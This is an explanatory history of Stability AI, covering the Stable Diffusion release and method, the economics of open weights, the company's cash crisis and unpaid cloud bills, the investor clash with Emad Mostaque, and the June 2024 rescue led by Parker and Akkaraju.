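# Stability AI from near-collapse in 2024 to music tools in 2026

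## Stability AI, Stable Diffusion and the business of releasing models

Stability AI is a British artificial intelligence company that became famous in August 2022 with the release of Stable Diffusion, a program that makes a picture from a written description. Anyone could download the program for free, run it on a home computer and sell the pictures. Investors had put $101 million into the company by October, but by early 2024 it had almost no money left. A group of investors that included Sean Parker, a co-founder of the file-sharing service Napster, rescued it in June 2024 and made Prem Akkaraju, a film executive, its CEO.

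In October 2022 Stability AI (2022) introduced itself as the world's first "community-driven, open-source" AI company. By August 2026 it was offering "purpose-built AI products for professional creatives across music, gaming and entertainment", a line quoted in Tech.eu's *Stability AI raises $76M, with Warner and Sony investing* (2026). 24matins' *Stability AI se relance dans la musique avec Sean Parker aux manettes* (2026) presents the change as a turn from images to audio, with Parker pushing for it. Cheng's *Stability AI CEO* (2026) reports that Akkaraju, who has a commercial interest in the company's tools, predicted in September 2026 that within a year they would be essential to making all music. Journalists disagree about where the company is based. Nehrkorn's *Stability AI holt 76 Millionen Dollar von Universal, Sony und Warner* (2026) calls it a Los Angeles company, while Staley's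 *What is Stability AI?* (2026) puts its headquarters in London.

### The founders

Emad Mostaque, a former hedge fund manager, founded Stability AI with Cyrus Hodes. The two had also worked on a project to help governments use data against Covid-19, but it never properly launched. *Company Overview for STABILITY AI LTD (12295325)*, from the British company register Companies House, gives 4 November 2019 as the date of incorporation, though some accounts put the real start in late 2020.

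Hodes sold his 15 percent stake to Mostaque for $100 in two transactions, the second in May 2022, three months before Stable Diffusion came out. At the valuation investors accepted that autumn, the stake would have been worth about $150 million. Hodes sued in July 2023, alleging that Mostaque had led him to believe the company was practically worthless. The company replied that he had "seller's remorse".

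In the summer of 2022, a low valuation for Stability AI would have seemed plausible. *Inside the $1 billion love affair between Stability AI's 'complicated' founder* (Mathews and Garfinkle, 2024) describes the company's office above a fried chicken shop in London and its backlog of unpaid bills for computers rented from Amazon Web Services. A former employee told Mathews and Garfinkle that Mostaque was raising money from family, friends and "anybody who would listen to him".

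### Who made Stable Diffusion

The method behind Stable Diffusion came from CompVis, a German university group that Björn Ommer led first at Heidelberg and then at LMU Munich. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) set out to reduce the computing power that diffusion models need. Such a model is trained on pictures with random noise added. It learns to predict the noise by reducing the squared difference between its prediction and the actual noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps.

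Doing this on every pixel is slow. The researchers reported that training the strongest models of the time would have taken a single data-centre chip between 150 and 1,000 days, and that much of that work went into fine detail no viewer would notice. They therefore split the job between two networks. The first, the autoencoder, learns to compress a picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent representation, and to expand it again. The second, the diffusion model, works only on the small grid. With a compression factor of 8, one of the settings they tested, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64, which has a sixty-fourth as many positions to process. A text prompt steers the removal of noise at each step, and the autoencoder's decoder then turns the finished grid into a picture in a single pass. This design is called a latent diffusion model, and it also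 works for sound.

Turning the method into Stable Diffusion took more pictures and far more computing power. By then Patrick Esser, one of the paper's five authors, had joined Runway, a start-up that makes AI tools for video. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credits him and Robin Rombach of LMU with leading the work. Stability supplied the computers, a cluster of 4,000 high-end Nvidia chips. Training used 256 of them for a little over three weeks, or about 150,000 chip-hours in total, and cost about $600,000. LAION, a German non-profit, supplied the dataset of captioned images from the web.

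The researchers' own credits follow the same division. On the project page, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Stable Diffusion*, they thank Stability for "a generous compute donation", and the model's documentation in Hugging Face's *Stable-Diffusion-v1-1* lists only Rombach and Esser as developers. Ommer's tone changed over time. In LMU Munich's *Revolutionizing image generation by AI* (2022), he said that the extra computing power and training examples had turned his group's model into one of the most powerful of its kind. He later told Forbes, as quoted in PetaPixel's *Stability AI, Makers of Stable Diffusion, Could Be in Huge Trouble* (2024), that Stability "did not even know about this thing when we created it".

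The two remarks are compatible, because the first concerns the trained model of August 2022 and the second the method of December 2021. Few users would have guessed from the name Stable Diffusion that Stability did not invent the method. It paid for the training run, contributed some work by its own researchers and organised the release. Without that money, the Munich group would still have had a good paper, but a weaker model.

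### Free to download

Researchers got access to Stable Diffusion on 10 August 2022, going by the date of Kirn (2022), *Stable Diffusion, generative AI tool, now available in public release*, and the public got access on 22 August. Rival image generators such as OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Midjourney ran only on their makers' servers. Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that the crucial difference was that "they released the whole thing".

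That included the weights, the numbers a network learns in training. The program code is useless without them. A model has open weights when its maker publishes these numbers for others to download and run, usually under licence conditions. Stable Diffusion's weights filled a few gigabytes. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, the model needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a good gaming computer had, and the licence permitted commercial use. The package included a filter for unwanted images, which users could adjust.

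Users paid no fee per picture, and no supplier could change the model or take it away. Programmers could also retrain it for purposes its makers had never considered, and they soon did, for anime characters among other things. Two months after the launch, Stability AI said more than 200,000 developers had downloaded the model. The company also reported well over a million registered users on DreamStudio, its website for people who did not want to install anything.

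*Digital Media Firm Stability AI Raises Funds at $1 Billion Value*, a Bloomberg News article, reported larger figures from Mostaque: more than 1.5 million DreamStudio users, and more than 10 million people a day using Stable Diffusion through all channels. The second figure can only be an estimate, since nobody can count the people who run a downloaded file at home. If it was roughly right, it was a warning to investors that most people were using the model outside DreamStudio. Even if every DreamStudio user had logged in every day, they would have made up only about 15 percent of the total.

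### The $101 million round

The popularity soon attracted investors. About ten days after the test version appeared, an employee of Coatue, a New York hedge fund, wrote to Mostaque to introduce himself. Within another ten days, Mostaque told a confidant that he had an offer. Mathews and Garfinkle, who had access to messages and company documents, report that in September Coatue agreed to invest $50 million at a valuation of $500 million. Lightspeed Venture Partners, a Silicon Valley firm, then joined as co-leader. The deal closed on 19 September, raising $101 million at a valuation of $1 billion, up from the $100 million at which smaller investors had valued the company weeks before.

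This was a seed round, normally the first and smallest sum that a start-up raises from professional investors. The median company at that stage was valued at $12 million. Stability announced the money on 17 October 2022, and that evening Mostaque asked his guests from a stage in San Francisco, "Is Stability hype or real?" The company did not name a valuation in its announcement, and it declined to comment when Bloomberg News reported the $1 billion figure, citing one anonymous person. The later account by Mathews and Garfinkle supports that figure.

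### Why open weights are hard to charge for

Coatue's first letter to Mostaque had praised openness, and both lead investors argued publicly that a free model spreads fast and that outside developers improve it. The company could then earn money from DreamStudio, a paid API (which lets other companies' software send requests to Stability's servers) and custom versions of the model for large customers.

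Any other business could sell the same things as Stability. A competitor could download the weights, run the model on rented computers and charge less, because it did not have to recover the cost of training. It owed Stability nothing because the licence was royalty-free.

A dispute that same autumn showed how little control the company had kept. Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5, a newer version of the model, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In a thread there titled *Legal issue(s)*, staff member julien-c reported that Stability had asked for the model's removal as a leak of its intellectual property. Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach and thanked Stability for "the compute donation". Another participant copied out the licence, which grants perpetual, irrevocable rights that extend to models built on the original. Stability withdrew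 its request without a court ruling, and version 1.5 stayed online.

Stability AI had paid for a model but could neither charge for copies nor decide when the next version came out, and it would have to pay again to train the next model. "For a long time, they were just giving these models away for free", a former employee told Mathews and Garfinkle, while the company looked for revenue elsewhere. It found little. An internal forecast from October 2023, which The Decoder cites from Forbes, put the year's income at $11 million and its costs at $153 million. Open weights help explain the low income, but the costs resulted from how Mostaque's company chose to spend.

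### Sean Parker and Prem Akkaraju

Parker was 19 when he helped start Napster in 1999. Its users copied songs from one another's computers without paying, and lawsuits from record companies shut it down. In The Information's *Sean Parker Spreads the Gospel of AI Music*, he calls his younger self an "outlaw renegade". He later became the first president of Facebook, then joined Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's investment firm, where he invested early in Spotify. The streaming service pays record companies for the music it plays.

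Akkaraju and Parker founded The Screening Room, which proposed to deliver new films to people's homes. Its shareholders included Steven Spielberg and Martin Scorsese. Akkaraju ran Weta Digital, the New Zealand visual effects company behind *The Lord of the Rings*, from 2020 to 2022, and Parker joined its board. Cheng reports that Akkaraju argues his film background helps Stability AI in its dealings with Hollywood.

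### Terms from finance and music

A young company usually spends more than it earns and covers the difference with investors' money. Burn is the cash it loses each month, and runway is the number of months until the cash is gone. A company that takes in $1 million a month and pays out $5 million burns $4 million a month. If it has $24 million in the bank, its runway is six months.

When a company needs money before anyone can agree on what it is worth, it may issue a convertible note, a loan meant to turn into shares later. Suppose an investor lends $1 million on a note with a 20 percent discount. If new investors buy shares at $10 each a year later, the loan converts at $8 a share, into 125,000 shares, ignoring interest. If no new investors buy shares, the note remains a debt.

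The majors are the three largest record companies: Universal Music Group, Sony Music Group and Warner Music Group. Each owns many familiar labels; Sony, for example, owns Columbia Records. All three took part in Stability AI's August 2026 funding round, according to a company announcement reported in *Universal, Warner and Sony just bought into an AI model* (Dina, 2026).

A piece of recorded music carries two copyrights, one in the song (melody and words) and one in the recording, and they often have different owners. Dolly Parton wrote "I Will Always Love You", and Whitney Houston made the most famous recording of it. A film-maker who wants to use Houston's version needs permission from both copyright owners. If the film-maker hires another singer to record the song, permission from the song's owner is enough.

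A DAW, or digital audio workstation, is software that musicians use to record, arrange and mix music. A producer using Ableton Live, a popular DAW, might record a singer on one track, add drums on a second and then adjust the volume of each.

### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 November 2019 | Stability AI Ltd incorporates in Britain |
| December 2021 | Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues publish the latent diffusion method |
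| 22 August 2022 | Stability AI releases Stable Diffusion to the public |
| 17 October 2022 | Stability AI announces $101 million in funding |
| September 2023 | Stability AI launches Stable Audio, its first music generator |
| 23 March 2024 | Mostaque resigns as chief executive |
| 25 June 2024 | Stability AI announces new investment, a reported $80 million, and names Akkaraju chief executive |
| November 2025 | The High Court in London rules on Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI |
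| May 2026 | Stability AI releases Stable Audio 3 |
| 25 August 2026 | Stability AI announces $76 million in funding from investors including the three majors |
| 4 October 2026 | 24matins reports the company's turn to music |

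## How the company ran out of money and lost its founder, 2022 to March 2024

Stability AI raised $101 million in September 2022 and had less than $4 million left thirteen months later. Most of what outsiders know about those months comes from internal documents that reporters obtained and from anonymous sources, because the company was slow to publish accounts. According to Endole's *Stability Ai Ltd*, a digest of British company filings, it filed its accounts for the year to March 2023 in September 2024, more than eight months after the normal deadline.

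### Where the money went

The fullest figures come from the October 2023 forecast that Forbes saw. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion creator Stability AI fights for survival amid financial turmoil* lists the main items as $99 million for computing in 2023 and $54 million for staff. These add up to all $153 million of forecast costs, so offices, lawyers and travel must either be included in them or be missing from the forecast.

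Stability rented its computers, mostly from Amazon Web Services (AWS), with smaller amounts from Google Cloud and CoreWeave, a company that specialises in AI data centres. Mostaque boasted that the AWS cluster was one of the ten largest supercomputers in the world. The $99 million could have paid for 165 repeats of the $600,000 training run behind Stable Diffusion, but the company spread its chips over many projects. It said it had models for images, video, audio, 3D objects, language and computer code. Mostaque also promised AI models tailored to individual countries, which the company never managed to build. Nobody has published a breakdown by project, so we can't tell how much of the $99 million went on useful training, failed experiments or idle chips.

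Stability employed nearly 200 people in October 2023, so its staff costs averaged roughly $270,000 per person. Soon afterwards, Sifted, a news site that covers European start-ups, compared the company with two rivals. Mistral, in France, had raised $537 million and employed 51 people, while Aleph Alpha, in Germany, had raised $641 million and employed 84. Stability had raised less than a fifth as much as Mistral but had almost four times as many staff.

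Mostaque responded that building AI models is expensive for everyone. He said other companies had spent much more for a fraction of the revenue, and that OpenAI had had seven years and over a billion dollars, "plus Microsoft". His point about the industry is fair, but OpenAI had Microsoft's backing, and Anthropic had Amazon's and Google's. Stability had no such partner and was spending at a rate of $153 million a year, with $101 million from its investors.

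### What came in

The same forecast included $11 million of revenue from DreamStudio, the API and custom work, or a little over $900,000 a month. Stability held talks with Samsung, Snap and the design company Canva, any of which could have become a large customer, but the talks produced no deals.

Revenue grew during the year, by Mostaque's account. In a post on X that November, since deleted, he said the company had made $1.2 million in August and was on track for $3 million in November. A spokesperson declined to comment on the post when Bloomberg asked about it (Bergen and Metz, 2023, *Fresh off an Intel investment, Stability AI looks for buyers*).

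In December 2023 the company began charging businesses a subscription, from $20 a month, to use its models commercially. Nicol-Schwarz, a Sifted reporter, says this put its most advanced models behind a paywall for companies. Larger customers paid more, but at $20 a month the company would have needed about 590,000 subscribers for a full year to cover the gap between its 2023 costs and income. Mostaque has since conceded that the focus on revenue began only in late 2023, more than a year after the release of Stable Diffusion.

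Management was relying on a different product for 2024. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, reports from the Forbes documents that the company planned to rent out computers it was itself renting. It expected this to bring in $139 million that year, or 98 percent of its revenue. The idea was sound in theory, because chips were scarce and a company that has reserved more than it needs can charge others to use the spare ones. Stability told investors it would offer a "managed service", which implies that engineers would look after the customer's work, but one employee told Forbes that "there wasn't any management happening". It is also unclear whether Amazon's contract allowed the company to rent the machines to others.

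The 98 percent is also odd because it leaves only about $3 million for everything else Stability sold in 2024, as much as Mostaque said it was earning in November alone. Either the percentage is wrong, or the forecasters did not believe sales would stay at the level he claimed.

The numbers for early 2024 also conflict. Forbes saw a forecast from February with revenue of $5.4 million against costs of $8 million, and *Instability at Stability AI* treats the $5.4 million as the company's income for that month. In May, The Information reported revenue of less than $5 million for the whole first quarter and a loss of more than $30 million. Khushi relayed these figures for Reuters in *Stability AI discusses sale amid cash crunch, The Information reports*, and Stability did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

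Income in February alone cannot exceed income for the whole quarter. The forecast may have been too optimistic, or the two figures may measure different things. If a customer pays $1.2 million in February for a year's access, a sales team may count all of it that month, while an accountant counts $100,000 a month. The quarterly figure is safer to rely on because The Information reported it after the quarter had ended.

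### How long the cash could last

In October 2023 Intel agreed to invest through a convertible note, which Bergen and Metz put at just under $50 million. Forbes later found that only $20 million had come in. Two people told Bergen and Metz that the money depended partly on Stability using Intel's processors over the following months, but the company denied that any of its capital came with such a condition. It is unclear whether the $4 million in cash included any of Intel's money.

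The runway therefore depends on whose figures one uses. The table divides $4 million, and then $24 million, by the monthly burn.

| Who obtained the figures | Monthly costs | Monthly revenue | Monthly burn | Runway on $4 million | Runway on $24 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbes, forecast for 2023 | $12.8 million | $0.9 million | $11.8 million | 10 days | 2 months |
| Bloomberg, autumn 2023 | $8 million | $3 million | $5 million | 24 days | just under 5 months |
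| Forbes, forecast of February 2024 | $8 million | $5.4 million | $2.6 million | 6 to 7 weeks | 9 months |
| The Information, first quarter of 2024 | $11.7 million | $1.7 million | $10 million | 12 days | 10 weeks |

At three of the four rates, the company would have run out of cash in under five months, even with Intel's $20 million. It lasted longer because it stopped paying some of its suppliers.

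Data Center Dynamics lists the arrears in the October forecast. The company was paying AWS $1 million less than it owed for July and did not plan to pay the $7 million for August when it fell due. The bills for September and October were still to come. It also owed Google Cloud $1 million and CoreWeave $600,000. An unpaid bill adds to a company's losses but does not reduce its cash. Computing costs averaged about $8.3 million a month, so paying none of them would have cut the burn in the first row from $11.8 million to about $3.6 million.

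This may also explain why Bloomberg's sources put spending at $8 million a month when the forecast implied nearly $13 million. If they were describing money that left the account, the difference could be bills that Stability had put off paying. Stability's cash fell from $101 million to $4 million in thirteen months, an average net outflow of about $7.5 million a month, which is consistent with that explanation.

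The accounts that Stability eventually filed support the reporting that it had little money left. According to Endole's *Stability AI*, the British company had £3.29 million (about $4.2 million) in the bank at the end of 2023. It owed £55.87 million (about $71 million) and had total assets of £12.26 million. Other companies in the group may also have held cash.

Akkaraju later played down the danger, but he had reason to present the company he took over as sound. Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying that Apple was 90 days from bankruptcy in 1997 and that "They were closer than this company was." Given the figures above, that can be true only if the suppliers were willing to keep waiting for payment.

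### Unpaid bills and future commitments

By May 2024 Stability owed close to $100 million to cloud providers and others, about as much as a year of computing at its 2023 rate of spending. Reports the following month also gave a figure of about $300 million, which Complete Music Update (2024), citing The Information, describes as future obligations, separate from the existing debt. The Drum's *Weekly AI Recap* (2024), citing The Wall Street Journal, gives the same sums and adds that most of the $300 million was for cloud computing.

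The $100 million was for services the company had already used, and the $300 million was for services it had promised to buy. Cloud providers often reserve chips for a customer, or lower the price, in return for a promise to spend a minimum amount over several years. A start-up that promises to spend $10 million a year for three years still has to pay $10 million in the second year, even if it needs only $4 million worth of computing.

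The unpaid bills would have worried a new investor because suppliers could claim the new money. A $100 million investment might have gone entirely to pay for the previous year's computing, leaving nothing for research or sales. If the company went bankrupt, suppliers would also be paid before shareholders.

The commitments threatened any plan for the future. A new chief executive could dismiss staff and cancel projects, but the company would still have to pay its largest cost. The $300 million would have covered about three more years of computing at the 2023 level, and the company had expected to earn only $11 million that year. Investors had to read the contracts to find these commitments, because such promises usually do not count as liabilities on a balance sheet. Stability got out of both obligations only in June 2024, when its suppliers agreed to give up their claims as part of the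 rescue.

### The investors turn against Mostaque

Coatue had doubts about Mostaque long before the cash ran low. After the funding round, David Cahn, a Coatue partner, helped run Stability day to day and worked on its strategy. He left for another investment firm at the end of January 2023. Three months earlier, Sri Viswanath, the Coatue partner on Stability's board, had publicly praised Mostaque's vision. But by the time Cahn left, Viswanath had told the company that it should hire a new chief executive, a person familiar with the matter told Mathews and Garfinkle.

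Former employees described a company with little structure. Staff in London might work on marketing one day and something different the next. In December 2022 Mostaque could not be found for a time, and employees had to improvise when investors wanted to speak to him. He has said openly that he has Asperger's, and he explained that he takes a few days "off the grid" each quarter because of it. He defended his approach to strategy, saying that Stability was an "applied deep tech company" and that it would have been "weird" to have a defined business strategy so early. He did admit to "some poor choices in leaders", whom he had fired.

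The investors asked Mostaque to raise more money in 2023. The company met several investment firms, and Bloomberg reported a target valuation of about $4 billion, although Mostaque disputes that they formally discussed a price. Nobody invested on those terms. A former employee blamed the lack of a data room, the set of confidential documents that prospective investors expect to examine. Mostaque kept saying it would be ready in two weeks, but it never appeared. Mostaque says that existing and strategic investors who asked for access got it, and that others did not because no formal fundraising had begun.

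Then, in June 2023, Forbes published an investigation accusing Mostaque of exaggerating his credentials and the company's partnerships. PetaPixel's *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* (2023) reports some of the allegations and his replies. Forbes wrote that he had named UNESCO, the OECD, the World Health Organization and the World Bank as partners when pitching to investors. Three of them told Forbes they had no record of a partnership. UNESCO knew only of a Covid-19 data project from the company's early days. Mostaque replied in a blog post that he had worked with these organisations on that project.

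Forbes also reported, citing three former employees, that AWS had threatened to cut off Stability's access to chips over millions of dollars in unpaid bills. Mostaque said the company had "some payment timing issues" as it grew, all settled by August 2022. But a former employee told Mathews and Garfinkle that the company cleared the backlog only after Coatue and Lightspeed invested, and their deal closed in September. The later date suggests that investors' money, not income from customers, paid the arrears. A year later Stability was behind on its bills again, and it had no second funding round to pay them.

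After reading the investigation, Clark wondered in *Stability AI Drama Spotlights VC Accountability* whether Stability would be the AI boom's "first spectacular flameout". The investors, Coatue and Lightspeed, had more than a month to examine the company before the deal closed. They spoke to customers, ran a background check on Mostaque and read the contract with Amazon, which showed them where the computing costs would come from.

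One investor told Mathews and Garfinkle that he and Mostaque "started to speak less" after the article. Lightspeed complained more specifically, telling Stability's leaders that the cash position had surprised it and that some recent figures did not match what it had heard before. Neither the figures nor Stability's reply is public, so it is impossible to tell whether the cause was deception, poor bookkeeping or a wrong forecast.

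Both firms gave up their board roles that autumn. Lightspeed's Gaurav Gupta stepped down as a non-voting observer over what Bloomberg called differences of opinion about the company's direction. Coatue gave up its seat on 5 October, possibly because Intel was about to invest and Coatue owned a large stake in Intel's rival AMD. But on 24 October Coatue wrote to the company to demand that Mostaque resign and that the company negotiate a sale. It also asked what Mostaque, his wife Zehra Qureshi and two other executives earned, and wanted directors from outside management to approve future bonuses. Mostaque replied that the board had always approved such payments.

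Coatue could not force Mostaque out. He held a majority of the votes, and by his account no mechanism existed to remove him. Joseph Jacks, another investor, took his side and told Mathews and Garfinkle that Mostaque was a visionary whose bad investors had "tried to kick him out of his own company". Neither firm sold its stake, and both invested more in June 2024, after Mostaque had left.

### The lawsuit over a $100 stake

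Hodes, the co-founder who had sold his stake to Mostaque for $100, sued Mostaque and the company in a federal court in California on 13 July 2023. He alleged fraud, misrepresentation and breach of fiduciary duty, which is the duty of someone running a company to treat its other owners fairly. His argument depends on what Mostaque knew when Hodes sold him the first part of the stake in October 2021 and the rest in May 2022. Hodes also accused Mostaque of spending company money on himself, including rent for a London apartment. Mostaque and the company dispute the allegations, and the case has not gone to trial.

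Estimates of what Hodes lost vary a lot. *Stability AI cofounder sold stake now worth over $500 million for $100* (Mollman, 2023) gives a much higher figure than the $150 million implied by the 2022 funding round. A 15 percent stake worth over $500 million would value the whole company at over $3.3 billion, which is closer to the price Stability was hoping for in 2023 than to any price an investor had paid.

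The company's financial trouble does not show who is right, because Stability could have been short of cash in May and still been very valuable by September, after it released Stable Diffusion in August. The court would have to establish what Mostaque knew in May and what he told his co-founder. In the meantime, a buyer of the company would have taken on a fraud claim over 15 percent of its shares, as well as its debts and the copyright suits over its training data.

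### No buyer and a shrinking research team

Bergen and Metz reported in November 2023 that Stability had been looking for a buyer. It had approached Cohere, a Canadian company that builds AI models for businesses, which declined to talk. It had also approached Jasper, which makes software for writing marketing copy. A spokesperson said that several parties had expressed interest but that "we are not trying to sell the company". The spokesperson also called Mostaque's leadership "instrumental to Stability's success".

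Mostaque also approached Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI models run on. According to Forbes, those talks broke down quickly after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, asked tough questions. Talks with Hugging Face, another Coatue investment, also failed. On 22 March 2024, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked on Twitter whether his company should buy Stability and open-source its next image model, Stable Diffusion 3.

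A buyer would have wanted Stability AI mainly for its staff. The Decoder's *Stability AI reportedly runs out of money and in negotiations to sell* lists the likely attractions as 70 to 90 researchers and engineers, some of the company's technical methods and the Stable Diffusion name. The weights of the older models were already free to download.

Bloomberg reported in August 2023 that several senior recruits had left Stability soon after joining because of its disorganised culture. Ed Newton-Rex, who led the audio team, resigned later that year over copyright. In March 2024 Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann and Dominik Lorenz, three of the five researchers who wrote the paper behind Stable Diffusion, also resigned. They had joined Stability after the first release and led the development of later versions. Former employees from its office in Freiburg, Germany, later founded Black Forest Labs,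 which also makes image generators and by August 2026 was one of the country's most valuable start-ups.

Stability kept the trained models and the name, but it had lost the people best placed to improve its main product, and competitors were catching up. OpenAI had launched DALL-E 3 in September 2023, Midjourney was rapidly releasing new versions, and Adobe had a similar product.

### Mostaque leaves

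Mostaque resigned as chief executive and left the board on 23 March 2024, within days of the report that the researchers had gone. He said he wanted to work on decentralised AI, meaning systems that no single company controls, and that he had been thinking about leaving for a month. Forbes described a more forced exit, in which the company's backers had united against him. Both accounts can be true. He controlled the votes, so the decision had to be his, but by then the company could not pay its bills and nobody would finance it under him.

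He told Mathews and Garfinkle that "there are better CEOs than me to scale a business", but he doubted that anyone else could have built the same research team. He wrote elsewhere, "We made a company that could do hard things, but not easy things." He thought a good new chief executive with a head for business would make the company succeed.

The board temporarily put Shan Shan Wong, the chief operating officer, and Christian Laforte, the chief technology officer, in charge. In April they cut about 10 percent of the staff (Skim AI, *Stability AI Company Profile*), and by late June about 170 people remained (The Decoder, *Stability AI gets new CEO and funding*). Based on the 2023 figures, cutting a tenth of the payroll would have saved around $5 million a year, but the company had just lost more than $30 million in three months.

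### Costs, revenue or management

The Information stressed how hard it was to make money from free software once rivals such as OpenAI and Midjourney had appeared. This was a real weakness, but it cannot account for most of the gap between Stability's revenue and its costs. If the company had earned $44 million in 2023, four times its actual $11 million, it would still have been $109 million short, more than it raised in its 2022 funding round. It needed fourteen times its actual revenue to cover its costs. A paywall in 2022 would have helped, but it might also have reduced the popularity that attracted investors.

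Lower costs would have helped far more. With half the computing and staff, and the same poor sales, the shortfall would have been about $65 million for the year, and the $101 million would have lasted around eighteen months. Stability would still have been unprofitable, but its managers would have had time to introduce subscriptions and find customers before they had to negotiate with unpaid suppliers.

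Stability's management chose to take on these costs by building six kinds of model at once, hiring nearly 200 people and promising hundreds of millions of dollars to cloud providers. Mostaque controlled the company at the time. Dan Jeffries, an early adviser and briefly an executive, told Mathews and Garfinkle that the only strategy the company ever carried out was Mostaque's.

Some of the case against Mostaque is weaker, because many of his critics were anonymous former employees or investors who stood to lose money, and stories of missed meetings and broken promises are hard to check. But the company's own forecast shows the spending, the late payments and the late start on sales, and Mostaque admits the late start. The best-supported explanation is therefore that he managed the company's money badly. He built up costs that only another large funding round could have covered, before he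 had either the round or the customers. Weak sales and doubts about his word then made that round harder to get.

In May 2024, after his departure, the company still owed close to $100 million and, under Wong and Laforte, was again talking to at least one possible buyer.

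## The $80 million rescue of June 2024

On 25 June 2024 Stability AI announced new investors and a new chief executive, Prem Akkaraju. Press reports put the new money at about $80 million, less than the company owed. The rescue was possible because suppliers reportedly cancelled about $100 million of unpaid bills and released the company from about $300 million of future payments.

In a recapitalisation like this one, new investors put in money, creditors give up some of their claims, and earlier shareholders end up with a smaller part of the company. Stability published only some of the terms. The others come from anonymous sources, a company document that reporters saw, and the records of firms that trade private shares.

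| Part of the deal | Status | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Who invested | Announced | Five investment firms and four individuals |
| New management and board | Announced | Akkaraju as chief executive, Sean Parker as executive chairman |
| Amount | Reported | About $80 million, of which about $51 million by 25 June |
| Unpaid bills | Reported | Suppliers forgave about $100 million |
| Future commitments | Reported | Suppliers gave up about $300 million |
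| Value of the company | Estimated from share records | About $155 million, including the new money |
| What suppliers received in return | Unknown | |
| What Mostaque received for giving up control | Unknown | |

### How much the investors put in

Shortly before the announcement, The Information reported that Parker and Akkaraju's group was discussing an investment while Stability was still talking to possible buyers. *Stability AI Secures Significant New Investment* (Stability AI, 2024) then named five firms (Greycroft, Coatue, Sound Ventures, Lightspeed and O'Shaughnessy Ventures) and four individuals (Parker, Akkaraju, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and venture capitalist Robert Nelsen) as the investors. The company called this an "initial round" but did not give the amount or mention its debts.

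The $80 million figure first appeared in The Wall Street Journal. Reuters' *Cash-strapped Stability AI raises $80 million with new CEO and board* (2024) and Bloomberg Law's *Stability AI Names New CEO, Raises $80 Million in Fresh Funds* (2024) each attribute it to one unnamed person, possibly the same one. Stability would not say how much it had raised, according to a TechCrunch report reposted as Creative Collaboration's *Stability AI lands a lifeline from Sean Parker, Greycroft* (2024). Stability AI's *The Entertainment Industry's Biggest Names Back Stability AI* (2026) gave only the total raised under Akkaraju, $232 million, not the amount of the 2024 round.

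The most detailed evidence is a company document dated 25 June, which the cryptocurrency publication DL News saw and described in *Lightspeed Ventures among crypto VCs piling millions into startup Stability.AI*. By then Stability had issued almost 2 million shares for about $51 million, and it could sell more for another $29 million. The total is $80 million, so the press figure was probably the target for the whole round. The company had raised a little under two-thirds of that on the day of the announcement.

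Greycroft, a venture capital firm, invested about $20 million. Parker's fund Retspan put in almost $12 million, Coatue $4.9 million and Lightspeed $2.4 million. That leaves about $12 million for everyone else, including Akkaraju and Schmidt, whose individual sums are unknown. Greycroft invested considerably more than Parker, though much of the coverage described the group as his.

The "another 3 million or so" shares that DL News says the remaining $29 million would buy were probably the total for the round. Almost 2 million shares for $51 million is about $26 each, but 3 million shares for $29 million would be less than $10 each, and investors in the same round normally pay the same price. *Stability AI stock*, a page on Forge, a marketplace for private shares, lists a round called Series 1 with 3,166,327 shares at $26.06, or $82.52 million in all. At that price, $80 million would buy just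 under 3.1 million shares.

Forge dates Series 1 to 5 March 2025, more than eight months after the announcement. *Stability AI Stock*, from the rival marketplace Nasdaq Private Market, gives the same date but a total of $78 million. Most likely, the round opened in June 2024 and the company kept selling shares until the following March. Forge also lists some investors whom Stability had not named in June, such as the advertising group WPP. Stability later counted two equity rounds under Akkaraju, which also fits this explanation because the other was the Series B of August 2026.

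### Why $80 million was not enough

Stability owed its suppliers about $100 million, so even the whole $80 million would have left it about $20 million short, with nothing for salaries. The $51 million received by 25 June would have covered only about half the bills. Stability had also committed to pay suppliers $300 million in future, which brought the total to about $400 million, five times the new money, although the commitments would have fallen due over several years.

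Without those claims, the money would last much longer. Staff cost $4.5 million a month in the 2023 forecast, and monthly revenue in early 2024 was about $1.7 million, leaving a gap of $2.8 million. At that rate, $51 million would have lasted about eighteen months, excluding computing costs. The company could also choose how much computing to buy, instead of paying for the amount Mostaque's management had committed to.

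All public information about the suppliers' concessions comes from the press. Complete Music Update's *Stability AI raises new finance, appoints Sean Parker as Chair* (2024) relays The Information's report that "cloud providers and other suppliers" agreed to them. Accounts of The Wall Street Journal's report differ on the size of the cancelled debt. The Drum puts it at "as much as" $100 million, while SiliconANGLE's *Stability AI appoints new CEO and closes funding round reportedly worth $80M* (2024) puts it above $100 million. Ben's Bites' *Stability AI says it closed a new funding round*, a short summary of the Journal's report, refers only to "some suppliers".

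Under that wording, Stability may still have owed money to suppliers outside the deal. None of these reports names the suppliers that agreed. Stability's largest overdue bills in late 2023 were from Amazon, so the deal could hardly have worked without Amazon.

### Why a cloud supplier might forgive a debt

A supplier has little reason to insist on a debt if it expects to recover almost none of it. At the end of 2023, the British company owed more than four times the value of its assets. If it had gone bankrupt then and a liquidator had sold those assets for their full book value, creditors would have received at most 22 pence for each pound owed. Cash alone would have covered 6 pence. The liquidator's fees would have come out first, and buyers had little reason to pay much for the older models, which anyone could download.

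If the new investors rescued Stability AI, its suppliers would keep a customer that might buy computing again. But the investors had little reason to put in money if it would go towards the previous year's bills. A supplier that refused to forgive the company's debt therefore risked ending the deal and recovering only a small fraction of what it was owed.

Each supplier also had a reason to hold out, because it might get paid in full from the new money if all the others forgave their debts. Investors in a rescue can prevent this by making their investment conditional on enough creditors agreeing. It is not known whether Parker's group did so.

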